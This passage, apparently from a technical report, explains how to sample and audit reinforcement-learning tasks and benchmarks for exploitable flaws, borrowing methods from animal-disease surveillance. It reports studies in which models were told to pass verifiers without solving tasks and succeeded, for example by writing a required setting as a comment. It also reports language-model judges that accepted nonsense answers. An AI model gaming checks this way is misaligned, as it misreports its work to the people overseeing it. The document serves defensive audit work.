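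Vets see the same pattern on farms, where infection spreads between neighbouring animals. In *Evaluation of sampling methods for effective detection of infected pig farms*, Murato, Hayama and colleagues (2020) simulated a building with 600 pigs in 40 pens. Testing five pigs chosen at random worked equally well whether the infected pigs were scattered or clustered, and had about a 95 percent chance of detecting the infection when 45 percent of the pigs were infected. Testing five pigs from one pen did worse. The simulated infection fills one pen before spreading to the next, so at 45 percent it would fill 18 of the 40 pens, and a vet who picked one pen at random would have only a 45 percent chance of detecting it.

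Grouping does matter for a random sample if the inspection is imperfect. The formula for missed flaws treats each inspection as an independent chance to notice a flaw. If all 100 tasks have the same flaw, an auditor who fails to recognise it once will probably fail every time. If the auditor has an even chance of recognising that kind of flaw, the power is about 50 percent however many tasks are inspected.

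### When drawing in groups saves work

Choosing whole groups first is called cluster sampling. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* distinguishes a one-stage version, which examines everything in the chosen groups, from a two-stage version, which examines a random sample within each. Auditors may prefer either version to a simple random sample because it saves preparation. A simple random sample of 300 tasks would usually include tasks from all 50 sources, so the auditors would have to get every source's software running. If they chose ten sources first, they would have to do this for only those ten.

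A two-stage audit needs two design rates, one for the share of sources affected and one for the share of flawed tasks within an affected source. Ausvet's online calculator for animal-disease surveys takes both rates and finds the cheapest combination of sample sizes. The survey plan for deer in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* covers up to 100 areas, which is enough to detect the disease if it is present in 3 percent of areas. The plan includes 30 animals from each area, which is enough to detect the disease there if it affects 10 percent of the animals.

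In the invented example, auditors who want a 95 percent chance of including a single bad source must visit 48 of the 50 sources. If they also want a 95 percent chance of finding a flaw that affects 10 percent of that source's tasks, they must inspect 27 tasks in each source they visit, or 1,296 tasks. The combined power is about 91 percent, compared with 94 percent for a simple random sample of the same size, and the only saving is that the auditors don't have to prepare two of the sources. Cluster sampling makes more sense when a collection has hundreds of sources and the auditors are willing to miss a flaw confined to one or two of them.

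### The design effect

Drawing tasks in groups also makes an estimate of the flaw rate less precise. If the true rate is 1 percent and all the flaws are in one source, four in five audits of ten sources will estimate a rate of zero. One in five will find about 15 flawed tasks among 300 and estimate 5 percent.

Statisticians measure this loss by the design effect, the factor by which a way of drawing the sample raises the variance of an estimate above that of a simple random sample of the same size. Lynn and Gabler attribute the usual formula to Kish (1965):

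design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks inspected per source, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two tasks from the same source. To define it, give each flawed task the value 1 and each sound task the value 0. If f is the flaw rate, then:

ρ = (chance that two random tasks from one source are both flawed − f²) / (f × (1 − f))

When ρ is 0, a flaw in one task gives no information about others from the same source. When ρ is 1, the tasks in a source are either all flawed or all sound. For values in between, if one task is flawed, the chance that another from the same source is also flawed is f + ρ × (1 − f), where f is the flaw rate. With a flaw rate of 1 percent and a ρ of 0.2, that chance is 20.8 percent.

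Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derive the formula from a model in which every observation has the same variance, two observations from the same group have a covariance of ρ times that variance, and observations from different groups are uncorrelated. The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of each observation with every other. With m tasks from each source, each task is correlated with m − 1 others, so it adds 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as much variance as an independent task would.

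A sample of 300 tasks, with 30 from each source and a ρ of 0.2, has a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. It estimates the flaw rate about as precisely as 300 / 6.8 ≈ 44 independent tasks would.

| Tasks per source | Sources visited for 300 tasks | Design effect if ρ is 0.2 | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.8 | 167 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.8 | 107 |
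| 30 | 10 | 6.8 | 44 |
| 100 | 3 | 20.8 | 14 |

Inspecting more tasks in the same sources helps very little. If the auditors inspected all 200 tasks in each of the ten sources, their 2,000 inspections would give the same precision as 49 independent tasks, compared with 44 for the original 300 inspections. The true precision is somewhat better, because the formula assumes that the sources visited are a small fraction of all sources, and here they are 10 of 50.

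When the number of tasks inspected varies between sources, the plain average is too low for m. Gabler and colleagues show that weighting each source by its number of inspected tasks gives a safe value. If 10 tasks are inspected from one source and 50 from another, the weighted average is about 43, compared with a plain average of 30.

In Abrich's audit, ρ was 1, at least for the error of repeating the last action. Within each of the 16 templates, all three variants gave the same result, so the design effect was 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The 48 tasks therefore gave as much information about this error as 16 tasks would have, one from each template.

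### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

Auditors can estimate ρ by inspecting the same number of tasks in each of several randomly chosen sources. They need two quantities. The between-source mean square, B, is m times the sum of the squared differences between each source's flaw rate and the overall rate, divided by the number of sources minus one. The within-source mean square, W, is m times the sum of each source's flaw rate multiplied by its share of sound tasks, divided by the number of sources times (m − 1). The estimate is then:

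ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1) × W)

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* applies this method to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had a foot examination.

Suppose a pilot inspects 10 tasks in each of 20 sources and finds six flaws, four of them in one source and one in each of two others. B is 0.085 and W is 0.023, so the estimate of ρ is 0.21. If the six flaws had come from six different sources, the estimate would be −0.03, and the auditors could treat it as zero.

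Such estimates are very imprecise. If the inspectors had missed one of the four flaws in the worst source, the estimate would have fallen from 0.21 to 0.12, and the design effect for 30 tasks per source from 7.1 to 4.5. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that the imprecision is worst when groups are few, and that for yes-or-no outcomes ρ depends on how common the outcome is. The method also tends to underestimate ρ, according to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* reports that medical pilots are often too small, with an average of eight groups.

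At a flaw rate of 1 percent, a pilot of 200 tasks would contain only two flawed tasks on average, too few for a useful estimate of ρ. An auditor would do better to calculate the design effect for several plausible values of ρ, or to avoid needing ρ by drawing tasks at random from the whole list.

### Convenience samples

Auditors sometimes take whichever tasks come first or are easiest to run, which statisticians call a convenience sample. Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, cited earlier, began with the first 50 of 500 tasks in dataset order. Of these, 22 came from astropy, an astronomy package, and 28 from django, a web framework. None came from the benchmark's other ten repositories, a limitation Rajan notes.

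The older attacking model hacked 5 of 22 tasks in astropy and 6 of 27 in django after Rajan excluded one task. These similar rates hint at a low ρ, but two repositories are too few to establish it. If ρ were 0.2, the 49 tasks would be worth about nine independent ones. Even that figure is too high, because the formula assumes the two repositories were chosen at random. The audit is good evidence about the tasks it examined and the difference between attackers, but weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

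A random draw would probably have taken little extra work, since SWE-bench has a separate environment image for each task. Rajan's later audits use better samples. For the second version of SWE-bench Pro, Rajan sampled 100 of 642 tasks across its repositories. For a set of NVIDIA training data, Rajan sampled 400 rewarded attempts from 229 repositories, in proportion to each repository's share.

Taking the first tasks on a list is a particularly bad way to draw a sample because developers often sort tasks by source or difficulty. If the invented collection is sorted by source, the first 300 tasks cover one source and half of the next. If all the flaws are in one source, and it is equally likely to be any of the 50, an audit of those 300 tasks has about a 4 percent chance of finding a flaw. *Sampling considerations for disease surveillance in wildlife populations* (2008) describes the same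 mistake in wildlife research, where scientists calculate sample sizes for random sampling but then test whichever animals are available.

### Inspecting shared components before sampling

Auditors can avoid most of these problems by treating shared code separately from the tasks that use it. They first list each task's source, generator, template, environment, test runner and judging prompt, with the version of each. A program can compile much of this list by comparing the files that tasks load.

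The next step is to remove duplicate tasks, because inspecting a second copy gives no new information. If the developer keeps the copies in training, the list should record how many there are, since the policy will attempt the problem that many times as often.

Next, the auditors inspect every shared component once. They don't need to sample because there are far fewer components than tasks. SWE-smith's 50,137 tasks share 128 environments, some parsers and five ways of making bugs. In the invented example, if the shared code of one source takes three hours to inspect, all 50 sources take 150 hours, about as long as inspecting 273 tasks. This includes the components behind sources that a small sample might miss.

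After repairing the shared components, the auditors draw a simple random sample of tasks and inspect what is specific to each, such as its tests, reference answer and wording. They still need this sample because shared repairs can leave many tasks hackable. Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier for all 102 of their Terminal Bench tasks to a separate sandbox that the agent could not modify. Without seeing the verifier's code, Claude Opus 5 then hacked 47 percent of the tasks, down from 87 percent. When it could read the code, it still hacked 99 percent. Only repairs to individual tasks lowered these figures further, to 18 and 72 percent.

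### Tracing a flaw to related tasks

When an inspector confirms a flaw, the auditors should trace it to its component and use the list to find every other task that uses that component. Two findings from one source strongly suggest that the flaw is shared, because two flaws that fell at random on the 50 sources would come from the same source only about 2 percent of the time.

If all 100 flaws in the invented example come from one faulty component, inspectors who find one flaw can trace the others, and repairing the component lowers the flaw rate from 1 percent to zero. The next table assumes that inspectors recognise every flaw in the tasks they inspect and that tracing finds every other task with the same flaw.

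| Origin of the 100 flaws | Flawed tasks repaired on average without tracing | With tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate mistakes | 3 | 3 |
| 10 components, each with 10 flawed tasks | 3 | 26 |
| 4 components, each with 25 | 3 | 53 |
| 2 components, each with 50 | 3 | 78 |
| 1 component with all 100 | 3 | 95 |

The 95 in the last row is an average over two outcomes, because the audit has about a 95 percent chance of leading to all 100 flaws and a 5 percent chance of leading to none. Tracing doesn't help when the 100 flaws are unrelated. It works best on widely shared flaws, which are also the most likely to teach the policy a habit that earns reward across tasks.

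Tasks that share a component do not always share its flaw. In one coding collection that Zarov and colleagues used, the policy could reach the reference solution in 519 of 2,698 tasks. Auditors should therefore turn the confirmed exploit into an automatic check and run it on every task that uses the component. They should also run known correct solutions to make sure the repair does not reject valid work. Abrich did both on a small scale, adding to each template a check that counted the new records. The checks rejected all six faulty runs and accepted all six correct ones, as well as 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests.

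A repair at the source can reach many tasks at once. Zarov and colleagues fixed a scoring error that let a policy submit the same work for grading more than once. They changed the shared library, and 48 environments then adopted the new version. But a repaired component needs to be inspected again, because a repair that blocks only the known exploit may be bypassed. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark and then reran BenchJack. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, because BenchJack found new ways around the others.

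Flaws found by tracing should not count towards the estimated flaw rate, because the auditors chose those tasks expecting to find flaws. Suppose a random sample of 300 contains three flawed tasks, all from one source, and the auditors then check that source's 200 tasks and find 97 more. The estimate for the collection before repair is still 3 out of 300, or 1 percent. Pooling all the inspected tasks would give about 20 percent.

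## Stratifying the collection and weighting the sample by risk

A simple random sample gives every task the same chance of inspection, even when auditors have good reason to distrust some tasks more than others. Auditors can instead divide the collection into strata, which are groups that they sample separately, and inspect more tasks where they expect more flaws. Unlike a cluster sample, a stratified sample normally draws from every group.

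Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks in the invented example are new and 8,000 are older. Eighty of the new tasks (4 percent) and 20 of the older ones (0.25 percent) have a flaw, so the overall flaw rate is still 1 percent.

### Dividing the sample between strata

Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the collection. With 300 inspections, the auditors examine 60 new tasks and 240 older ones. A simple random sample would contain roughly the same mix, so proportional allocation improves the result very little.

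Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise estimate of the overall flaw rate for a fixed number of inspections. It takes more tasks from strata that are large or whose tasks vary a lot. If N is the number of tasks in a stratum, f its flaw rate, and n the size of the whole sample, then:

inspections in a stratum = n × N√(f(1 − f)) / (sum of N√(f(1 − f)) over all strata)

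The square root is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a flawed task and 0 for a sound one. It is 0.196 for the new tasks and 0.050 for the older ones. Multiplying by the sizes of the strata gives 392 and 399, so 300 inspections split into 149 new tasks and 151 older ones. The split is nearly even because the standard deviation is about four times as large for the new tasks, but there are only a quarter as many of them. If inspection times differ between strata, the auditors divide each product by the square root of the time per inspection. If a new task took four times as long to inspect as an older one, a sample of 300 would contain about 99 new tasks.

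Risk-based allocation concentrates inspections on the tasks most likely to have a flaw. If the only aim is to find at least one flaw, and inspections take the same effort in every stratum, they should all go to the stratum with the highest chance of finding one. Among the new tasks, 95 percent power takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.96), or 74 inspections, compared with 299 for a random sample of the whole collection. At 33 minutes each, that is 41 hours instead of 164. *Efficient Sampling in Disease Surveillance through Subpopulations* (2024) similarly derives, under some assumptions, that detecting a disease outbreak requires testing fewer individuals in groups with a higher baseline risk.

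The next table compares the methods for the same 300 inspections. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated overall flaw rate.

| Allocation | New tasks | Older tasks | Power | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 60 | about 240 | 95 percent | 0.57 percentage points |
| Proportional | 60 | 240 | 95 percent | 0.57 points |
| Neyman | 149 | 151 | 99.8 percent | 0.46 points |
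| New tasks only | 300 | 0 | nearly 100 percent | no overall estimate |

A simple random sample would need about 474 tasks to match the precision of the Neyman allocation.

### The price of a wrong guess

Auditors don't know the flaw rates in advance. If they inspect 74 new tasks and no older ones, and both groups are 1 percent flawed, their power is 1 − 0.99^74, or 52 percent. If all 100 flaws are in older tasks, their power is zero. In either case, a clean result gives them no direct evidence about the older tasks, which make up four fifths of the collection.

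Neyman allocation is less fragile. If both groups are 1 percent flawed, the near-even split has a standard error of 0.67 percentage points, against 0.57 for a simple random sample. But if an auditor assumed that the older tasks had no flaws, their estimated standard deviation would be zero, and the formula would assign them no inspections.

A minimum sample in every stratum protects against both mistakes. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) used a similar safeguard when planning surveys for two cattle diseases that Switzerland had eliminated. To reach 99 percent power, they combined a random sample with a targeted sample of high-risk farms, each with 90 percent power. The chance that both miss the disease is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

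In the invented example, the auditors draw 150 tasks at random from the whole collection, then 37 more from the new tasks. Each sample has about 78 percent power, and together they give 95 percent. Alternatively, the auditors can inspect all 74 new tasks and at least 59 older ones. A sample of 59 is enough to detect a flaw rate of 5 percent among the older tasks with 95 percent power.

| Plan | Inspections | Power if rates are 4 and 0.25 percent | If both are 1 percent | If all 100 flaws are in older tasks |
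|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 new tasks | 74 | 95 percent | 52 percent | 0 percent |
| 74 new and 59 older tasks | 133 | 96 percent | 74 percent | 52 percent |
| 150 tasks from the whole collection and 37 new ones | 187 | 95 percent | 85 percent | 78 percent |
| 299 tasks from the whole collection | 299 | 95 percent | 95 percent | 95 percent |

The third plan seems the best compromise, since it requires 37 percent fewer inspections than a purely random sample and still works fairly well if the guess is wrong. Its random part also includes about 120 of the older tasks on average. Auditors who use this plan should check that the random part includes tasks from every stratum, and add a few inspections in any it missed.

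Setting a minimum sample for each stratum requires many inspections when there are many strata. Inspecting 59 tasks in each of 50 sources would take 2,950 inspections. A minimum of 10 would take only 500, but 10 tasks give 95 percent power only if at least 26 percent of the source's tasks have a flaw. Merging similar sources into a few strata is usually better.

### The formula from animal health

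Auditors rarely know the flaw rate of a stratum, but they may be willing to say that new tasks are several times as likely to have a flaw as older ones. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) describes a way to use such judgements in power calculations. The method represents each way a survey could detect a disease as a branch of a tree and multiplies the probabilities along that branch. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls it the current reference method for complex surveillance systems.

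The risk of a stratum relative to a chosen baseline is its relative risk. Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, write out the calculation for scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. The first step scales the relative risks so that their average over the whole population is 1:

scaled risk of a stratum = its relative risk / (sum of share of collection × relative risk over all strata)

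The next step spreads the design rate across the strata:

assumed flaw rate in a stratum = design rate × scaled risk

The auditors then calculate the power in each stratum from its assumed flaw rate and sample size, using the finite-collection formula that allows for missed flaws. The whole audit fails to find a flaw only if every stratum does, so:

overall power = 1 − (product of 1 − power over all strata)

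If new tasks are 16 times as likely to have a flaw as older ones, the average relative risk is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1, or 4. The scaled risks are 16/4 = 4 for new tasks and 1/4 = 0.25 for older ones. A design rate of 1 percent then becomes 4 percent for new tasks and 0.25 percent for older ones, the same rates as in the example. A sample of 74 new tasks and no older ones has 95 percent power.

At an overall rate of 1 percent, the collection has 100 flaws. Even if all of them were in the new tasks, only 5 percent of new tasks would have a flaw, so the sample can never fall below 59 tasks in this example, however large the relative risk. An auditor who omits the scaling might multiply the design rate by 16 and assume that 16 percent of new tasks have a flaw, which is impossible here.

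Scaling can also raise a risk. In *Utility of surveillance data for planning for dengue elimination in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*, Bannister-Tyrrell, Hillman and colleagues (2023) give children aged 5 to 14 a relative risk of 2, with children under 5 as the baseline. Most residents are over 30 and have a relative risk of only 0.1, so girls aged 5 to 14 have about 3.6 times the average female risk.

The next table shows how much the sample depends on the relative risk when the overall design rate stays at 1 percent.

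| Relative risk of new tasks | Assumed flaw rate, new | Assumed flaw rate, older | New tasks needed for 95 percent power | Power of 74 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 percent | 0.25 percent | 74 | 95 percent |
| 4 | 2.5 percent | 0.63 percent | 119 | 85 percent |
| 2 | 1.7 percent | 0.83 percent | 179 | 71 percent |
| 1 | 1 percent | 1 percent | 299 | 52 percent |

Vets often work with much smaller relative risks than 16. Di Piazza and colleagues analysed over five million European scrapie tests, which included 6,734 cases. Animals that had not been slaughtered for food, such as those found dead on farms, had 1.61 times the risk of animals that had, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.19 to 2.18. Sheep had 1.19 times the risk of goats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Malta assumed a relative risk of 1.2 in a survey for a dog tapeworm. According to *Assessment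 of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, this raised the calculated power of testing 333 dogs from 95.7 to 97.8 percent. That is about the largest gain a relative risk of 1.2 allows, since no group can then have more than 1.2 times the average risk.

A developer has far less data than the vets. If auditors found six flaws in 149 new tasks and one in 151 older ones, the new tasks would appear six times as risky, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.7 to 50. Auditors can allow for this uncertainty by planning for the less favourable values. Di Piazza and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations with varying relative risks and accepted a survey only if at least 95 percent of the simulations reached the required power. An auditor who thinks the relative risk lies between 2 and 16 can plan for 2 and inspect 179 new tasks,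 plus a minimum number of older ones.

Combining several risk factors can also leave too few units in the highest-risk group to fill a sample. For one of their two diseases, Blickenstorfer and colleagues took relative risks for five factors from a survey of experts, which gave 32 possible combinations. If they could have tested only farms with all five factors, they would have needed at most 58 for 99 percent power. But only one of Switzerland's 52,176 cattle farms had all five. The combined survey they could carry out needed 1,241 farms, against 2,259 for a random sample, and cost 40 percent less. For the other disease, which had weaker risk factors, the saving was 8 percent.

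Software can do the arithmetic. RSurveillance's *Effective probability of infection (EPI)* documents a function that takes a design rate, relative risks and population shares and returns the rate to assume in each group. Ausvet's *Simple risk-based surveillance* calculates the sample size online. It assumes that cases do not cluster within groups and that someone follows up every positive result to rule out false alarms. If auditors sample at random within each stratum, clustering matters only when they might fail to recognise a shared flaw, and changing the strata does not solve that problem.

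### Drawing tasks by training frequency

The methods so far count tasks, but exposure depends on how many episodes use flawed tasks, and a training run may not use all tasks equally. Auditors can account for this by selecting each task with probability proportional to its number of planned episodes.

Financial auditors do the same with money in monetary-unit sampling. They treat every dollar in the accounts as a separate item, draw dollars at random, and inspect the invoices they belong to. An invoice for 10,000 dollars is therefore 100 times as likely to come up as one for 100 dollars, which is useful because errors in large invoices could distort the accounts most.

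For training tasks, the auditors list every task with its planned number of episodes and keep a running total. They draw random numbers between 1 and the final total, which is 4,096,000 in the invented example. If the first task has 500 episodes and the second has 300, any number from 1 to 500 selects the first and any number from 501 to 800 selects the second. If a task is drawn more than once, the auditors inspect it once but count the result for each draw.

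Suppose the 100 flawed tasks receive 10 percent of the episodes, or 4,096 each, while each sound task receives about 372. If auditors draw tasks in proportion to their episodes, each draw has a 10 percent chance of selecting a flawed task. Reaching 95 percent power then takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) draws, which rounds up to 29. The auditors need to inspect at most 29 tasks, which takes about 16 hours. If they drew 29 tasks with equal chances instead, their power would be 25 percent.

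Flawed tasks might well receive more than their share of training, because some developers drop tasks that the policy always or never solves. These filters would keep a task that is too hard to solve honestly but can occasionally be exploited, and would remove an equally hard task that has no flaw. No published audit appears to have measured this effect.

If the flawed tasks instead received only 0.2 percent of the episodes, the auditors would need about 1,500 draws. But those tasks would produce only a fifth as many rewarded exploits as they would if all tasks came up equally often, so missing them would matter less. The design rate for such an audit should therefore be a share of episodes, not of tasks. The earlier formula for the tolerable flaw rate, T/(E × p), gives that share directly, without assuming equal frequencies.

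The method works only if the planned frequencies are roughly right. Many training systems change the mix of tasks as the policy improves, so a list made before training may soon be out of date. The auditors can use the log of an earlier run as a guide and draw a new sample when the mix has changed noticeably. Frequency also doesn't measure severity, so a task that gives the policy access to a real network may deserve inspection even if it is rarely used.

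### Which risk signals to use before training

The invented example assumes that new tasks have more flaws. This is plausible, because nobody has trained on them yet or had time to report problems, but no published audit appears to compare a developer's new tasks with its older ones. There is more evidence for other signals, though some of it is about how much harm a flaw would do rather than how likely a task is to have one.

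Difficulty mostly affects how training responds to a flaw, because an exploit on a hard task earns a larger advantage. In the main experiments of Lyu and colleagues, patterns with up to 9.4 rewarded exploits per step failed to take hold on easy problems, whereas 1.92 per step was enough on hard ones. These results give no reason to expect more flaws in hard tasks. Difficulty is easy to measure. Lyu and colleagues had the policy attempt each of 21,845 problems eight times. Doing the same for the 10,000 tasks in the invented example would take 80,000 attempts, about 2 percent of the training run.

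A trial run with a smaller model can give a more direct signal. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when a model with 4 billion would start to hack. Across eight training plans, the predicted and actual order in which hacking began had a rank correlation of 0.85. They also report that acting on the simulator's ranking of risky problems delayed hacking in further training runs. But both models trained on programming problems with known loopholes, so a trial run may reveal less about flaws that nobody knows how to detect.

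Using a language model as the verifier is another common warning sign, but these judges vary too much to form a single stratum. Lyu and colleagues gave language-model judges nonsense answers to 471 mathematics problems. One judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63 percent of the problems, while the model it was built from accepted it on 13 percent. A third judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 nonsense patterns on at most 0.4 percent. Auditors should therefore treat each judge as its own stratum and run a fixed set of bad answers through it first.

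Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor substitute for this test. Lyu and colleagues measured how well several measures separated the patterns that policies later exploited from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge's acceptance rate for a pattern scored 0.937, and exposure scored 0.974. The judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, worse than chance, though only four judges contributed to that comparison.

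Suspicious pass rates can identify individual tasks to inspect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 software-repair tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later release of the software had added such a parameter, so the model had apparently learned of the parameter from public release notes. An unexpected pass can therefore come from a leaked answer or an exploit, and both are worth inspecting. Scores from automated screening can also flag tasks for inspection.

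### How much the source of a task reveals

A task's source is the easiest signal to record, and one large audit shows that flaw rates can differ widely between sources. Zeng and colleagues examined 1,860 tasks from five collections in which agents work at a computer's command line. They told three models to pass each task's verifier without solving the task. The models could not see the verifier's code. A language model then reviewed the 4,848 passing attempts and classed 75 percent as cheats. Some were very simple. In one task, the verifier searched a configuration file for a required setting, and the agent added the setting as a comment, which had no effect on the computer.

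The models found a working exploit for 409 tasks, or 22 percent. The rate was higher in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare leading models. There, they found one for 47 of 89 tasks, or 53 percent. A simple random sample of 100 tasks from the whole set would contain about five from Terminal-Bench 2.0, too few to reveal the difference. Sampling a minimum number of tasks from every source would probably have revealed it.

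SETA, a set of 1,376 tasks that its developers built by an automated process, had 238 hackable tasks, or 17 percent. The other four sources together had 171 hackable tasks among 484, or 35 percent, after removing duplicates. An auditor who assumed that automatically built tasks were riskier would have sampled more heavily from the stratum with the lower rate.

Even these rates are uncertain. *Terminal Wrench*, an earlier account by an overlapping group (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), apparently describes the same audit, since it reports the same number of tasks, the same three models and the same 3,632 successful cheats. But it confirms only 331 hackable tasks, and only 14 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

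| Source | Hackable according to Zeng and colleagues | Hackable according to Bercovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 47 (53 percent) | 14 (16 percent) |
| SETA (1,376 tasks) | 238 (17 percent) | 241 (18 percent) |
| All five sources (1,860 tasks) | 409 (22 percent) | 331 (18 percent) |

Bercovich and colleagues narrowed the set to 395 candidates, attacked these again and spot-checked the results by hand. This may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the later count of 409 exceeds the number of candidates. A task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 2.6 times as likely to be hackable as a task from elsewhere in the set by the later count, but slightly less likely by the earlier one.

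Zeng and colleagues also checked the first 49 tasks with a reported cheat by hand and found no false alarms. The false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6 percent, or higher if those 49 tasks were unusual, but false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the difference. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that the maintainers have since revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, though not necessarily all because of exploits. An auditor could reasonably treat Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a separate stratum with a generous minimum sample, but should not base a small targeted sample on a relative risk of 2.6.

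### Recovering an overall flaw rate

When auditors inspect some strata more heavily than others, the share of flawed tasks in their sample no longer estimates the share in the collection. Suppose they find six flaws among the 149 new tasks in the Neyman sample and one among the 151 older ones. The raw share is 7 in 300, or 2.3 percent, more than twice the true flaw rate.

Inverse-probability weights correct this. Each inspected task counts for as many tasks as it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. The chance for a new task was 149 in 2,000, so each inspected one represents 13.4 tasks. Each older one represents 8,000/151, or 53 tasks. The estimate, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is:

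flaw rate = (sum of the weights of the flawed tasks found) / (number of tasks in the collection)

This gives (6 × 13.4 + 1 × 53) / 10,000, or 1.3 percent. If the auditors had not found the flaw in the older group, the estimate would have been 0.8 percent. Over many samples, the estimates average out to the true rate, provided that the auditors recognise every flaw in the tasks they inspect and raise no false alarms.

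Large weights make such an estimate erratic. Suppose the auditors inspect 290 new tasks and only 10 older ones, so that each older task represents 800 tasks. In about 39 audits out of 40, none of the 10 older tasks is flawed, and the estimate is around 0.8 percent. In the other audit, one flawed older task adds 8 percentage points. The standard error of the overall estimate is 1.3 points, about the same as for 60 tasks drawn at random, even though the auditors inspected 300.

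Kish's quick check for this problem doesn't require flaw rates. Auditors square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. The result is approximately the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision. For this sample, it is 16. This is lower than 60 because the check assumes that tasks with large weights are as likely to be flawed as the others. If the older tasks are cleaner, less precision is lost.

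The problem is worse when auditors draw by training frequency. If they make 300 draws and find a flaw in a task with only 10 of the 4,096,000 planned episodes, that task counts as about 1,365 flawed tasks after weighting, which adds 14 percentage points to the estimated flaw rate. Auditors can avoid this by reporting the unweighted share, which estimates the share of episodes that fall on flawed tasks. To estimate the share of tasks as well, they should draw a separate simple random sample. Capping the largest weights also steadies the estimate, but it introduces a bias whose size the auditors can't measure. A minimum sample in every stratum is better because it prevents extreme weights. With 59 older tasks in the sample, no weight in the invented example exceeds 136.

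Weights can't help with tasks that had no chance of selection. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, examined only the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any issue they raised. The reviewers found material defects in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

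Most of these defects cause correct work to be rejected. In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not share. One set of tests imported a function by a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One such problem came from a change that fixed three faults, but its description covered only one. A further 5.1 percent had other defects.

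At least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are defective, since the audit found 82. It supports no higher figure, because the other 362 problems had no chance of selection. Applying the 59.4 percent rate to the whole benchmark would probably give a large overestimate, because one would expect tests that reject correct work to be concentrated among problems that a model often fails. The other 362 cannot all be assumed sound either, since a problem with weak tests is easy to pass and would seldom have been among the 138.

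A small random sample of the other 362 problems would have allowed an estimate for the whole benchmark. If a tenth of them were defective, inspecting 50 would have given an estimate of the overall rate to within about 6 percentage points. OpenAI's choice made sense because it wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or faults in the benchmark. A developer looking for exploits in training tasks would need to include the problems that models pass.

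## Screening every task by machine and checking a sample closely

Closely inspecting a sample leaves most flawed tasks in training, while a program can check every task but makes more mistakes. Two-phase sampling combines both methods. First, a cheap automated screen checks the whole collection, for example by having a language model read each verifier or try to cheat it. Auditors then closely inspect the tasks the screen flagged and a random sample of the rest. The screen thus splits the collection into a small, risky stratum and a large, cleaner one.

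Suppose the screen has a sensitivity of 60 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound tasks. In the invented example, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound tasks | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All tasks | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |
| Flaw rate | 10.8 percent | 0.42 percent | 1 percent |

Inspecting the 555 flagged tasks at 33 minutes each takes about 305 hours and reveals 60 flaws, if the inspectors recognise every flaw in the tasks they examine. The unflagged tasks still contain 40 flaws. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the inspectors must examine another ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.00424), or 706, tasks. (The formula for finite collections gives 681.) The whole audit then takes 1,261 inspections, or about 694 hours.

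A simple random sample of 1,261 tasks would contain only 12 or 13 flawed ones. The two-phase audit finds 63 on average, 60 among the flagged tasks and three among the others. If the auditors repair what they find, 37 flawed tasks remain instead of 87.

The screen also makes it much quicker to find a first flaw. About one flagged task in nine is flawed, so inspecting 27 randomly chosen flagged tasks gives 95 percent power to find at least one flaw. A random sample of the whole collection needs 299 inspections for the same power.

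### What a full screen costs

Language models have become cheap enough to run on every task. In one of Rajan's audits, they checked attempts that had earned reward in a set of NVIDIA training data. A model wrote two short test programs for each attempt, to compare its behaviour with that of the reference solution. The audit reached a result for 384 attempts and cost 2.51 dollars. Rajan's other audits cost more per item:

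| What the models checked | Total cost | Cost per item | Cost of 10,000 items at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
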